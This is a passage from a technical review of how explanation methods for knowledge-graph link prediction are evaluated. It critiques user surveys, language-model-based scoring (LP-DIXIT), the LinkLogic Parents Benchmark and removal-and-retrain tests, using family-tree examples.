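Instead of rating rules in advance, researchers can show people the explanations that methods return. *KGExplainer* reports a study of this kind on a dataset of blood relationships with 3,007 people and 12 relations. The study used 20 predicted links, picked at random from the test data, and four explanations for each, generated with KGExplainer, Kelpie, and two methods that return paths, DRUM and PaGE-Link.

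The respondents were students and professors, some of whom knew nothing about knowledge graphs. For each link, they saw the four explanations drawn as small graphs, without the names of the methods, and chose the one that best explained why the model had predicted it. At least three people answered each question. Respondents chose KGExplainer's explanation in 65 of the 78 judgements (83.3%), compared with about 25% expected by chance.

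Hiding the names was a sensible precaution, and the margin is large. But the sample is small, and the 78 judgements are not independent, because an unusually good or bad drawing affected everyone who answered that question. People also only picked the explanation they liked best of four, so the result doesn't show whether any of the four was good.

The explanations also differed in size and shape. On this dataset, KGExplainer's explanations averaged 9.8 links at its usual setting, compared with 3.1 for PaGE-Link and 8.3 for Kelpie. Unlike Kelpie, KGExplainer always returns a connected graph. People may have preferred explanations that looked complete and joined the two relatives, regardless of which links the model used.

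The respondents could not know which links those were. The same paper includes a test closer to the model, in which the researchers gave KGExplainer's imitation of the model only the links in an explanation. Among the answers that originally ranked first, 34.6% still did so with KGExplainer's explanations, compared with 27.6% with Kelpie's and 27.0% with randomly chosen connected graphs. KGExplainer's lead was much smaller than in the survey. The imitation is imperfect, so neither result settles which links the original model relied on.

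It is also unclear how well the model predicted the 20 links. TransE, the embedding model listed for KGExplainer's family experiments, ranked the right answer first for only 12.6% of its test queries. If the researchers picked links without checking the ranks, some of the winning explanations may have given convincing reasons for answers that the model did not rank first.

### A language model in place of the user

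Surveys take time, and researchers have to repeat them for every new method. *LP-DIXIT* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) replaces the human respondents with a large language model. It draws on the idea that people understand a prediction if they can work out the system's answer from the same input, so an explanation should make that answer easier to guess.

For each prediction, the language model receives the query twice, once without the explanation and once with it. If q is the query, x is the explanation, LP(q) is the link predictor's answer and S is the language model's guess, the score is

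$$F(q,x) = \mathbf{1}[S(q,x)=LP(q)] - \mathbf{1}[S(q,\varnothing)=LP(q)]$$

The symbol 𝟏 stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and ∅ means no explanation. The possible scores are:

- +1 if the guess is right only with the explanation
- 0 if the explanation makes no difference, because both guesses are right or both are wrong
- −1 if the guess is right only without the explanation

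Suppose the link predictor answers the query (Maria, grandparent, ?) with Johann Georg. The language model first predicts Leopold. When given Maria's two parent links, it predicts Johann Georg instead, so the explanation scores +1.

The prompt tells the language model to complete the triple with one entity so that the statement is true. It can also include solved examples and a list of entities to choose from. This instruction conflicts with the scoring when the link predictor is wrong, because the language model is asked for the true answer but the explanation is scored on whether that answer matches the predictor's. An explanation of a false prediction can score +1 only if it leads the language model to the same false answer. This may be reasonable for an explanation meant to show what the predictor will do, but a user deciding whether to trust the prediction needs to know that it is false.

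When a query has several true answers, a true guess can be counted as wrong. For example, if the predictor answers (Leopold, child, ?) with Maria, the language model's guess of Wolfgang counts as wrong. An explanation that mentions Maria could then score +1 just by indicating which child the predictor chose.

### Checking LP-DIXIT against known explanations

Barile and colleagues built GRainsaCK, also released in 2025, to run this evaluation from start to finish. The library trains a link predictor, selects its top-ranked predictions, runs the explanation methods, and prompts a language model to make the guesses. It reports each method's average score and its shares of +1, 0 and −1. The shares distinguish a method whose explanations never make a difference from one whose explanations help as often as they harm, since both average zero.

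GRainsaCK can also test LP-DIXIT itself. In this mode, it takes explanations already marked 1, 0 or −1 in a dataset and measures how often the language model's scores match those marks. The datasets are FR200K and the two synthetic ones, FRUNI and FTREE.

The published summary of the LP-DIXIT study reports "an overall agreement" with user evaluations, but no figure for any of the three datasets. The paper on GRainsaCK explains how to calculate precision and recall for each mark, but doesn't report the results either. Barile (2025) released 1.48 GB of result files in *Results of LP-DIXIT experiments*, so other researchers can examine the agreement in detail.

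Even a high figure would need careful interpretation, because the marks in FR200K mean something different from LP-DIXIT's scores. Barile and colleagues ranked the users' ratings and split them by quantile into three groups, the lowest of which gets −1 for "not intuitive". In LP-DIXIT, −1 means that the explanation turned a right guess into a wrong one. An unintuitive explanation could easily leave the guess unchanged and score 0, which would count as a disagreement even though both evaluations were sensible.

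GRainsaCK treats every explanation in FRUNI and FTREE as useful, so a program that gave every explanation +1 would reach perfect agreement. Agreement on these datasets can therefore show how often a good explanation helps the language model, but not whether LP-DIXIT can detect a bad one.

d'Amato (2025), in *Link Prediction and Explanations on Knowledge Graphs*, lists a more fine-grained score and a dedicated user study as the next steps for LP-DIXIT. The user study seems the more important of the two. The FR200K respondents rated how intuitive rules were, and did not try to guess a link predictor's answers with and without explanations.

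### Why single facts did best

Barile and colleagues used LP-DIXIT to compare explanation methods and found that single-fact explanations were the most effective, which they summarise as "less is more". This seems to conflict with KGExplainer's survey, in which people preferred explanations with about ten links to paths with about three. However, the two studies used different datasets, methods and questions, and a connected graph of ten links may be easier to follow than three unrelated facts.

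The finding is also hard to reconcile with chained rules, where a single fact can't be the whole reason. For Maria's grandparent link, CRIAGE can return only (Leopold, parent, Johann Georg), which is half of the known path but contains the answer. A language model that has to reply with one name might choose Johann Georg just because his name is in the explanation. Kelpie could return several of Maria's own links, none of which includes the answer. Its explanation might then score lower even if those links had more influence on the predictor.

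Researchers could measure this effect with one of GRainsaCK's random baselines, which picks triples containing the predicted object. If a random fact that names Johann Georg helped almost as much as the one CRIAGE chose, most of the benefit would come from the name.

### A language model that already knows the family

Language models have very likely learned from Wikipedia, the source of the facts in DBpedia, so a model may already know who Louis XIV's parents were. If it guesses the link predictor's answer without the explanation, the explanation can score only 0 or −1, however good it is. The same kind of explanation could score +1 for an obscure cousin, so a method's average score would partly depend on how famous the people in its test queries were.

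This prior knowledge also affects the comparison with the users' ratings. An explanation through a shared mother has the same user rating for every pair of siblings, but LP-DIXIT could give it 0 for a king and +1 for a minor duke. Human respondents interested in French history would also have some prior knowledge, though probably about far fewer people.

The families in FTREE are generated, so a language model can't have read about them, but FTREE has no user ratings. FR200K has ratings but describes real people. Researchers could keep a model from recognizing these people by replacing their names with codes in both the queries and the explanations. The ratings would still apply because they are attached to the rules.

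## Changing the family graph and observing the explanation

Kumar-Singh and colleagues changed the facts about a family, whereas replacing names with codes changes only the information a language model has about it. They withheld a child link or added a sibling relation, then checked whether the explanation changed as the rules of kinship would suggest. They also wrote an answer key, so their study combines both kinds of test.

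### How LinkLogic chooses its paths

To explain (Maria, parent, Leopold), LinkLogic shifts the vectors of Maria and Leopold at random many times. It then looks for other links whose scores rise and fall with the score of the parent link. If s and o are the two vectors, the i-th shift gives

$$\hat{s}_i = s + \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_s^2 I), \qquad \hat{o}_i = o + \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_o^2 I)$$

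where 𝒩 is random noise, drawn separately for each number in the vector, and α and σ control its size. Kumar-Singh and colleagues used 1,000 shifts and set α to 1. LinkLogic calculates σ_s from the distance between Maria's vector and those of similar people, whom it finds by asking the model for Maria's likely parents and then for the likely children of each one. With α at 1, a typical shift is about as long as the distance from Maria to one of these people, so the noise is not a tiny nudge.

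The candidates are single links that contain Maria or Leopold, and paths of two links that join them. LinkLogic scores a path P of l links by

$$S(P) = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} -\log(1-f_j)$$

where f_j is the probability the model gives the j-th link. It keeps the 20 highest-scoring candidates for each type of relation. They don't have to be in the graph, because the model can score any combination of two entities and a relation.

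Taking the average lets a path make the list even if the model gives one of its links almost no chance of being true. For example, a path with one link at 0.99 and another at 0.03 scores 2.32, while a path with both links at 0.85 scores only 1.90.

LinkLogic then recalculates every candidate's score for each shifted pair of vectors and fits a regression:

$$\min_{\beta_j \ge 0} \left( \sum_{i} \Big( y_i - \sum_{j} x_{ij}\beta_j \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |\beta_j| \right)$$

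Here y_i is the score of the parent link after the i-th shift, x_ij is the score of candidate j after the same shift, and β_j is the candidate's coefficient. The first term favors a close fit. The second penalizes every coefficient above zero, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The explanation lists the candidates that keep a positive coefficient, from largest to smallest. Because coefficients can't be negative, LinkLogic never returns a link as evidence against a prediction.

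The regression is a simple approximation of the model near one prediction. Kumar-Singh and colleagues measure its fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that the regression explains on shifts it was not fitted to. An R² of 1 would be a perfect match, and the regression for Maria's parent link reached 0.703.

### The Parents Benchmark

The answer key, called the Parents Benchmark, covers 6,260 parent links from FB13, a part of Freebase with 13 relations. Kumar-Singh and colleagues made a second version, FB14, by adding 4,130 sibling triples. Each path type in the key has a confidence of 1 if it strictly implies the parent link and 0.5 if it doesn't.

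| Path | Example for (Maria, parent, Leopold) | Confidence | Contains both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed link | (Leopold, child, Maria) | 1 | yes |
| Through a sibling | (Maria, sibling, Wolfgang), (Wolfgang, parent, Leopold) | 1 | yes |
| Parent to sibling | (Leopold, child, Wolfgang) | 1 | no |
| Child to sibling | (Maria, sibling, Wolfgang) | 1 | no |
| Through the other parent | (Maria, parent, Anna), (Anna, spouse, Leopold) | 0.5 | yes |
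| Child to other parent | (Maria, parent, Anna) | 0.5 | no |
| Between the parents | (Leopold, spouse, Anna) | 0.5 | no |

The two types that include a sibling link apply only to FB14, and the reversed link counts only in the experiment where it is available to LinkLogic.

Two of the labels don't meet their own definition. (Maria, sibling, Wolfgang) does not imply that Leopold is Maria's parent, because it doesn't mention Leopold, and neither does (Leopold, child, Wolfgang), because it doesn't mention Maria. Kumar-Singh and colleagues include single links because they consider them reasonable parts of a good explanation, which is fair, but each link gets the confidence of the whole path. As a result, half of the sibling path counts for twice as much as the complete path through Anna, even though, of the two, only the path through Anna connects Maria with Leopold.

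FB14 defines siblings by their shared parents, so its sibling links also depend on the parent links they explain. Without (Maria, parent, Leopold), or the same fact stored as a child link, (Maria, sibling, Wolfgang) would not exist. If the researchers worked out the siblings before dividing the data, a sibling link in the training data can therefore reveal a parent link held back for testing.

### Scoring a ranked list

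LinkLogic returns a ranked list, and Jaccard similarity ignores order. Kumar-Singh and colleagues therefore used normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score from research on search engines. As Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, define it, each item contributes its relevance divided by a number that grows with its rank, and the total is divided by the best total possible:

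$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \frac{y_r}{\log_2(1+r)} \qquad \text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{ideal DCG@}k}$$

Here y_r is the confidence of the path at rank r, or 0 if the path is not in the key, and k is the number of top ranks that count. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter because it cancels out.

LinkLogic returned this list for Maria's parent link on FB13, with the reversed link withheld:

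| Rank | Coefficient | Path | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | (Maria, parent, Anna), (Anna, spouse, Leopold) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.329 | (Leopold, child, Wolfgang) | 1 |
| 3 | 0.312 | (Maria, parent, Anna) | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.300 | (Leopold, spouse, Anna), (Anna, child, Maria) | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.061 | (Leopold, ethnicity, Bavarians) | 0 |

The fourth path is the first one in reverse, and the key includes both because they carry the same information. To simplify the calculation, suppose the key contained only the first four paths. The DCG for the top three is 0.5/1 + 1/1.585 + 0.5/2, or 1.381. The ideal order puts the path with confidence 1 first, which gives 1/1 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.5/2, or 1.565. NDCG@3 is therefore 1.381/1.565, or 0.88. NDCG@1 is 0.5 because the top path has half the confidence of the best one.

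Swapping the first two paths would raise both scores to 1, but would put a link that doesn't mention Maria above a path that connects her with Leopold. Worse, if Maria had three siblings in FB14, a list of her three sibling links would have an NDCG@3 of 1 without naming Leopold.

High values of NDCG can also be easy to reach. In the simplified key, the worst order of the four correct paths still has an NDCG@4 of 0.84. Wang and colleagues prove that, without a cut-off, the score approaches 1 for every ranking method as the number of items grows, although it still distinguishes substantially different methods. An NDCG score is therefore useful mainly in comparison with another method's score on the same lists.

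Kumar-Singh and colleagues compared LinkLogic with their heuristic, which ranks the candidates by S(P) alone. LinkLogic's NDCG was about 40% higher at k = 1, and the lead shrank as k rose to 7. Some shrinkage is expected, since order matters less once k includes most of the correct paths. The heuristic's ranking doesn't depend on which link is being explained, so it could put a well-established fact about Leopold's profession first. LinkLogic's lead shows that the regression selects links related to the parent link, but not that it orders them better than other explanation methods would.

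### True facts, false facts and larger families

For each of the 13 relations in FB13, Kumar-Singh and colleagues sampled 100 true facts. They made false versions by swapping in another object of the same type, and nonsense versions by ignoring type, as in (Paul, spouse, New York). These are the averages:

| | True | False | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from the model | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
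| Paths per explanation | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fidelity (R²) | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The heuristic returned more than one path on average even for nonsense, while LinkLogic usually returned nothing for false facts. Kumar-Singh and colleagues describe LinkLogic's behavior as reluctance to explain false facts. Users might welcome this, since explaining a false claim could make it more convincing.

However, LinkLogic gives few explanations for false facts partly because it measures scores as −log(1 − f), which rises slowly when the probability f is low. If a shift raises a true fact's probability from 0.77 to 0.80, the score rises by 0.14. If it raises a false fact's probability from 0.03 to 0.06, the score rises by only 0.03. The penalty for using a path is the same in both cases, so for false facts the regression has little variation to explain and tends to set every coefficient to zero. Kumar-Singh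 and colleagues suggest switching to −log(f) to explain why a link is not true. Running that version on the same false facts would show how many of the missing explanations are due to the scale.

They also compared families of different sizes. As the number of siblings rose, LinkLogic returned about the same number of paths, whereas the heuristic returned more and more. Fidelity rose substantially between families with no siblings and families with one, then levelled off. They take this to mean that LinkLogic picks enough evidence and leaves out the rest.

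The short lists are good for readers, but they don't show how many siblings affect the model's score. When several inputs carry the same information, this kind of regression tends to keep one or two and drop the others. If the links to Wolfgang and Karl are equally good predictors of Maria's score, random noise may determine which of them appears. The comparison also uses different families, which may differ in other ways, rather than adding a brother to the same family and retraining the model.

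### Offering and withholding the reversed link

The remaining experiments cover 895 parent links in which the child has exactly one sibling, so the same types of path are available for each prediction. In the first of these, LinkLogic could use the reversed link, such as (Leopold, child, Maria). It ranked this link first 95% of the time, with an average coefficient of 0.93, compared with 0.38 for the second-ranked path. For Maria, the coefficients were 0.983 for the reversed link and 0.534 for her parent link to Anna.

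Kumar-Singh and colleagues present this as a sanity check, and failing it would have been a bad sign. Passing it may have more to do with the form of the model than with the Mozart family. The model is ComplEx, which scores a triple by

$$f(s,r,o) = \text{Re}\Big( \sum_i s_i\, r_i\, \bar{o}_i \Big)$$

before turning the result into a probability. Re takes the real part of a complex number, and the bar flips the sign of the imaginary part. If the vector for child is the vector for parent with every imaginary part flipped, then (X, parent, Y) and (Y, child, X) have the same score for any X and Y. The two scores would move together perfectly under any noise, and the reversed link would explain the parent link almost completely.

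The same would happen for a family whose child link was missing from the training data, because LinkLogic can score links that aren't in the graph. A coefficient of 0.93 therefore shows that the model has learned that parent and child are inverse relations, but not that it learned who Maria's parent is from the stored fact that she is Leopold's child.

In the second experiment, Kumar-Singh and colleagues withheld the reversed link. The path through Anna and the link from Leopold to Wolfgang became the top two paths for Maria. Paths of these two types were also the most frequent across the 895 predictions. The explanations became more varied, and most of the paths were relevant by the rules of kinship.

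They removed the child link only from the list of candidates. The model was unchanged and had probably been trained on that link, since 80% of the triples were training data. The new explanation is therefore the next-best description of the same scores. To find out what the model would use if it had never seen the link, they would have to delete it from the training data and retrain, as in the definition of a necessary explanation.

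### Adding a sibling relation

For the third experiment, they did retrain the model. On FB14, which includes sibling links, the path from child to sibling to parent appeared in explanations more often than the path through the other parent. This matches the key, where the sibling path has the higher confidence. The path through the other parent had been more common only when no correct sibling path was available.

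Maria's explanation changed in the same direction. (Leopold, child, Wolfgang) came first with a coefficient of 0.451, followed by another path involving Wolfgang at 0.423. The coefficient of the path through Anna fell from 0.550 to 0.352. The last item on the list was still an irrelevant link, but it was now Leopold's connection with Augsburg instead of his Bavarian ethnicity.

This is the most informative of the three experiments because the researchers changed what the model could learn. However, adding the sibling relation also added sibling links to the candidates in the regression, so they could appear in explanations for the first time. Retraining can also produce different vectors even on the same data. Retraining on FB13 from different starting points would help to separate these effects, as would training on FB14 while withholding the sibling links from LinkLogic. If explanations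 still shifted towards Wolfgang with those links withheld, the change would have to come from the model.

### Anne Frank's "spouse"

The least expected result is that LinkLogic returned a false spouse link between the sisters Anne and Margot Frank. This was one of the ten cases in which it linked siblings as spouses when the data had no sibling relation. Kumar-Singh and colleagues call these links pseudo-siblings and suggest that the model used the spouse relation in place of the missing one.

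If they are right, an explanation method could score better against the answer key by omitting a link that describes something real about the model.

ComplEx calculates the score of (Anne Frank, parent, Edith Frank) from the vectors for Anne, parent and Edith, without using those for Margot or spouse. The false marriage was not in the training data either, so the model cannot have learned Anne's parent from it. At most, the link shows that training placed the sisters' vectors so that the scores for "Edith is Anne's parent" and "Margot is Anne's spouse" move together. The underlying cause could be that the sisters have the same parents, which would be a good reason for the prediction, but the explanation mislabels it as a marriage.

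The retrained model correctly assigned six of the ten pairs to the sibling relation, but this is weak support for the researchers' account because the training data probably already listed most of those pairs as siblings. FB14 stores each sibling pair in two directions, and the researchers put each triple into the training data with a probability of 80%. If they divided the two directions independently, 96% of sibling pairs would have had at least one direction in training.

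The coefficients of the six links differed between the two models (U = 1, p = 0.004). The U test treats the two sets as unrelated, though they are the same six pairs measured twice. A paired rank test on six pairs can't give a p-value below 0.03.

Kumar-Singh and colleagues also found that the relation vectors for spouse and sibling have imaginary parts close to zero and vary together more than those for spouse and child. In ComplEx, any relation that holds in both directions must have imaginary parts close to zero, so the spouse and sibling vectors would have them even if the model had never confused the two relations. The comparison also uses the vectors from FB14, where the model had a sibling relation and no longer needed a substitute.

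The pseudo-siblings could instead be an artefact of how LinkLogic chooses candidates. It takes the 20 best spouse links even for someone who never married, and a sibling may be among the least implausible options. With so many candidates in the regression, some will match the score by chance. In one of the randomly chosen examples from FB13, LinkLogic explains the actress Ruth Hussey's marriage partly by her cause of death. Ruling out an artefact would require knowing how often LinkLogic returned false spouse links between people who were not siblings. Ten cases among siblings would be striking if there were none among other pairs, but not if there were hundreds.

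A third possibility is that the model made an ordinary error and gave the false marriage a high probability. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda (2026) show that models with accurate rankings can break many rules of kinship. In their invented opening example, a model predicts that Alice is the wife of her sibling Daniel. They tested three systems on a graph of 3,007 people, checking each prediction against the known facts and counting contradictions of rules that the data never breaks.

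| System | MRR | Average contradictions per strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL (learned rules) | 0.973 | 5.89 |
| CompGCN (graph network) | 0.912 | 426 |
| UniKER (embeddings and rules) | 0.874 | 62.5 |

CompGCN ranked the right answers higher than UniKER but produced about seven times as many contradictions. Under one rule, if X is Y's brother and Y is Z's sister, then X is Z's brother. In one run of each system, CompGCN's predictions contradicted this rule in 1,160 of 4,626 cases, or 25%, compared with 35 of 3,158 for UniKER. UniKER did worse on a rule about aunts, breaking it in 27 of 1,013 cases, compared with 6 of 662 for CompGCN.

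A model can make such errors even when the graph has separate relations for brothers and sisters, as this one does. Delplanque and colleagues did not test ComplEx or any explanation method, so their results make an error plausible for Anne Frank but do not show that one occurred. If the model gave (Anne Frank, spouse, Margot Frank) a high probability, that would mean it had the family wrong, whereas a low probability would suggest that the problem came from LinkLogic's choice of candidates.

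The predicted marriages could also be both an error in the model and a stand-in for sibling links. A model that had merged the spouse and sibling relations would predict marriages between siblings, and LinkLogic would be right to return them. The best test would be to retrain on FB14 without the ten sibling links in either direction. If the model still assigned those pairs to the sibling relation, it would have inferred this from the rest of the family.

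### What the study leaves untested

Kumar-Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their study is narrow. They tested one embedding model on one dataset, explained mainly parent links, and compared LinkLogic with one baseline. They describe the study as a close examination of a simple method and don't claim that LinkLogic is better than its competitors. LinkLogic also works only with models whose scores change smoothly when the embedding vectors shift.

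They acknowledge that most of the family links appeared in the training data in some form, because they divided the triples at random and each parent link has a matching child link. By the same calculation as for siblings, about 96% of parent facts would have had at least one copy in training. A model may have memorised that Leopold is Maria's parent, and could then predict this without using Wolfgang or Anna. Keeping both copies out of the training data would make the sibling experiment a test of inference.

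The average fidelity of 0.29 for true facts matters most when reading individual explanations, because an explanation can lack a path simply because the regression failed to capture that path's effect. Maria's explanation, with a fidelity of 0.703, is one of the better ones. Reporting fidelity beside each explanation would let readers give less weight to the poor ones.

Kumar-Singh and colleagues also call the Parents Benchmark the first benchmark for explanations of link predictions. Halliwell and colleagues had already published the Royalty datasets in 2021, but those datasets don't include known explanations for parent links, which are the only links explained in the Parents Benchmark.

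## Whether the model relied on the path the rule names

The grandparent rule explains why a grandparent link is true, but an explanation method should identify why the model predicted the link, and the model may have relied on something else. Kumar-Singh and colleagues found false marriages between siblings, which may be an example if their model used the spouse relation as a substitute. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, acknowledges that it isn't always clear whether a model used the known explanation. *Zorro* (2021) compares collecting a true explanation to asking the trained model what it was thinking, and calls this impossible.

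### Four combinations of model and method

Suppose a model correctly predicts (Maria, grandparent, Johann Georg). The model may have relied on the two parent links or not, whether or not the explanation method returned them.

| | Model relied on the parent links | Model relied on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Method returned the parent links | Matches the key and describes the model | Matches the key but misdescribes the model |
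| Method returned something else | Misses the key and misdescribes the model | Misses the key but may describe the model |

An answer key can only separate the rows. To judge faithfulness, a researcher also has to know which column each prediction belongs in.

Suppose the model follows the rule for 60 of 100 predictions and uses something else for the other 40. A perfectly faithful method returns the parent links 60 times, so it scores 60% if only exact matches count. A program that always returns the parent links could score 100% without any access to the model, although it describes the model correctly only 60 times.

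More generally, let u be the share of predictions for which the model used the rule's path, and S the share for which the method returned it. The share F of explanations that describe the model correctly then lies between these limits:

$$\max(0,\; S + u - 1) \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |S - u|$$

If u is 0.6, a method that scores 90% is faithful for between 50% and 70% of the predictions, and a method that scores 60% could be faithful for between 20% and 100%. Above 60%, a higher score lowers the maximum faithfulness the method can have. In practice u is unknown, so nobody can tell at what score this starts.

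One way to detect an explanation method that ignores the model is to run it on a broken model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes such a test for saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Researchers compared the maps for a properly trained network with those for networks with random weights or trained on random labels. Only two of the methods fully passed, and the others produced very similar maps whether or not the network worked. Failing the test does not prove that a method ignores the model, though, because on some tasks a network's architecture alone can produce sensible-looking maps.

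An RGCN with random weights would be an easy control for the Royalty tests. If GNNExplainer still returned both parent links for nearly every grandparent, its perfect recall would not be evidence of what the trained network had learned.

### Why a network may not use the known links

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) gives five reasons why a graph network might predict correctly without using the known explanation, or why a match with that explanation might mean little. Each has a counterpart in family graphs.

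One reason is the bias term, a learned constant that a network adds to its calculations. A network that separates true links from false ones can learn a value for this constant that makes "true" the default answer, and then respond only to signs that a link is false. Its prediction about Johann Georg would then not depend on any link. An RGCN can also predict without links when it has no bias term, because each layer adds a transformed copy of the entity's own vector. If Maria's starting vector contains enough information about her family, the network can make the prediction with every link masked.

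If the graph gives two good reasons for a fact, the network may use the one that isn't in the answer key. It may also need only part of the known explanation. For example, if Johann Georg is the grandparent of nearly everyone in the graph who has a parent link to Leopold's generation, Maria's own parent link could be enough to predict that he is her grandparent.

The known explanation can also be trivial to find. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out that on some existing datasets, simple baselines such as picking a random node or link can recover it. On those datasets, a correct explanation is weak evidence that the explanation method examined the network.

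The other two reasons are that the network may be too weak to have learned the intended pattern, and that its architecture may not suit the task. For instance, a one-layer RGCN cannot pass information from Johann Georg to Maria along two parent links, however well it is trained.

Faber and colleagues proposed three tasks to avoid these problems. In the infection task, the network predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected node in a random directed graph. The known explanation is the shortest path, and they score only nodes with exactly one shortest path, which rules out redundant evidence. In the community task, the network predicts which group a node belongs to. The saturation task tests how explanation methods handle evidence against a prediction, and how they handle a network whose confidence is already so high that small changes barely affect its output. By default, the code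 for their paper, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, uses a four-layer network and repeats each experiment ten times.

*GraphFramEx* (2022), which reviews earlier comparisons, lists five methods for this study, including GNNExplainer. It gives network accuracies between 0.81 and 1.00, so most of the networks were reasonably accurate.

GNNExplainer could not distinguish evidence against a prediction from irrelevant evidence. One reason, according to *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, is that its mask values for both tend towards 0. If strengthening a link always lowers the score, the best mask value for that link is 0. An irrelevant link doesn't affect the score, so the penalty for large explanations pushes its value towards 0 too. The paper also notes that changing the target label can reveal the evidence against the original prediction, because those links then raise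 the score.

Saturation is a particular problem for methods based on derivatives, such as ExplaiNE. In an invented example, a network gives Maria's grandparent link a score of 8, which is a probability of 0.9997. The probability then rises by only about 0.0003 for each extra unit of score, so every link has a derivative close to zero. This includes a parent link whose removal would lower the score by 10 and the probability to 0.12, so the derivative hardly shows that the link is essential.

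### How much the Royalty networks used the rules

Halliwell and colleagues trained RGCNs on the two Royalty datasets and got accuracies of about 0.70 to 0.80. Applying the rules to the complete graph would get every derived link right. So for a substantial share of the test triples, either the network failed to apply the rule or the split had hidden the triples the rule needed.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that half of the test triples are false, and that the network either applies the rule correctly or guesses. If it applies the rule to a share u of the triples, its accuracy is

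$$\text{accuracy} = u + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-u)$$

An accuracy of 0.70 gives u = 0.4, and 0.80 gives u = 0.6. The rule would then account for 57% to 75% of the true links that the network accepts, and lucky guesses for the rest. A faithful method's exact-match score could not exceed that percentage. These assumptions are crude, because a network with useful shortcuts would do better than guessing and would need the rule even less often to reach the same accuracy.

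DistMult gives a triple and its reverse the same score, so the network also can't have learned the grandparent rule as written. At most, it learned that two parent links connect the pair, in one direction or the other. This would hardly affect the accuracy figures, because swapping a random person into a true triple to make a false one rarely produces the reverse of a true triple.

Spouse links pose a different problem because DistMult gives a link and its reverse the same score. Training on (Anna, spouse, Leopold) therefore also raises the score of (Leopold, spouse, Anna). The prediction may result from training on the reversed link, even if the network does not use that link when it calculates the two vectors. GNNExplainer masks links only during that calculation, so it cannot detect this dependence.

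### Training the network towards the known explanation

One response is to make the network rely on the known explanation before testing any methods. *Impact of Injecting Ground Truth Explanations on Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* describes an attempt to do this with the penalty on distant entity vectors. In schematic form, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} d(h_i, h_j)$$

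where i is an entity in the predicted triple, j is an entity in its known explanation, d is the distance between their vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For Maria's grandparent link, the penalty pulls the vectors of Maria, Leopold and Johann Georg towards each other.

Explanation methods scored higher after this training, but that doesn't establish that the networks relied more on the parent links. Training could have reduced the penalty by giving the three people similar starting vectors, which doesn't require information to travel along those links. The penalty may also be why the networks' predictions got worse. If Leopold and Johann Georg have nearly the same vector, DistMult gives them nearly the same score for being Maria's parent, and the network can no longer distinguish her father from her grandfather. Masking the parent links before and after this training would show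 whether the network came to depend on them more.

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, penalise dependence more directly. They train networks to classify whole graphs and penalise the derivative of the output with respect to every node outside the known explanation. The penalty rises if such a node affects the output, so training reduces that effect.

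They tested this on molecules and on two synthetic datasets of 750 graphs each, in which half the graphs contain a particular shape, a triangle or a pentagon. They made each graph without the shape by generating one with it and removing a single link from every copy of the shape, which leaves the network little else to use in telling the graphs apart. They report that the penalty significantly improved accuracy on graphs that differed from the training data, for example in how densely their nodes were connected. Guidance from known explanations therefore doesn't always make predictions worse, although their tasks are quite different from link prediction.

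Zhang and colleagues then turned the procedure into a score for explanation methods. For each method, they trained a new network with the method's explanations as guidance and measured the percentage improvement in accuracy on unfamiliar graphs. An increase from 0.70 to 0.77 would count as 10%. The score measures whether an explanation identifies the causes of the label in the data. A program that always returned the triangle, without using the original network, should score very well, as does one that always returns the parent links in the 60% example.

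Guided training also replaces the original model with a new one. Researchers can use the new model, which probably relies on the rule's path, to check whether an explanation method finds that path. This is a useful minimum test, but a company that wants to explain its existing network would still not know whether that network uses the rule.

### Removing the explanation and retraining

Another response is to measure the effect of the returned triples on the model, without consulting the rule. Lonardi and colleagues give formal definitions for this. Let R_G be the rank of the predicted answer when the model trains on the full graph G, where 1 is the best rank. For a set of triples X, the two measures of effectiveness are

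$$\Psi_{\text{necessary}}(X) = R_{G \setminus X} - R_G \qquad \Psi_{\text{sufficient}}(X) = R_G - R_X$$

where the model behind R_{G∖X} trains without X, and the model behind R_X trains on X alone. Each kind of explanation is the smallest non-empty set that makes its measure as large as possible.

The requirements "smallest" and "as large as possible" can conflict. In an example from Lonardi and colleagues, removing one triple moves the answer from rank 1 to rank 16, and removing a different set of two triples moves it to rank 31. They consider neither explanation better, because the one with the larger effect is also longer.

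Their removal test on 50 top-ranked Freebase predictions, which used the ComplEx model, gave these results for necessary explanations:

| Method | Average triples removed | Answers that lost first place | Average fall in rank | MRR after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.821 |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.890 |
| Kelpie, one triple | 1 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.882 |
| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | 7 | 0.16 | 0.927 |
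| CRIAGE | 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.973 |

CRIAGE and the AnyBURL explainer have a similar average fall in rank, but the falls are spread differently across the answers. CRIAGE's figures are consistent only if one answer fell to second place and another to seventh, while the other 48 stayed first. The AnyBURL explainer's removals had small effects on seven answers. Lonardi and colleagues also attribute CRIAGE's average to a single prediction, so they recommend reporting several measures.

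Even with Kelpie, 36 of the 50 answers kept first place. The explanations may have been wrong, or the model may have had other evidence. The comparison has no control in which random triples are removed. Retraining can change ranks by itself, so some of the smaller effects, such as CRIAGE's two answers, might be unrelated to the triples in the explanation.

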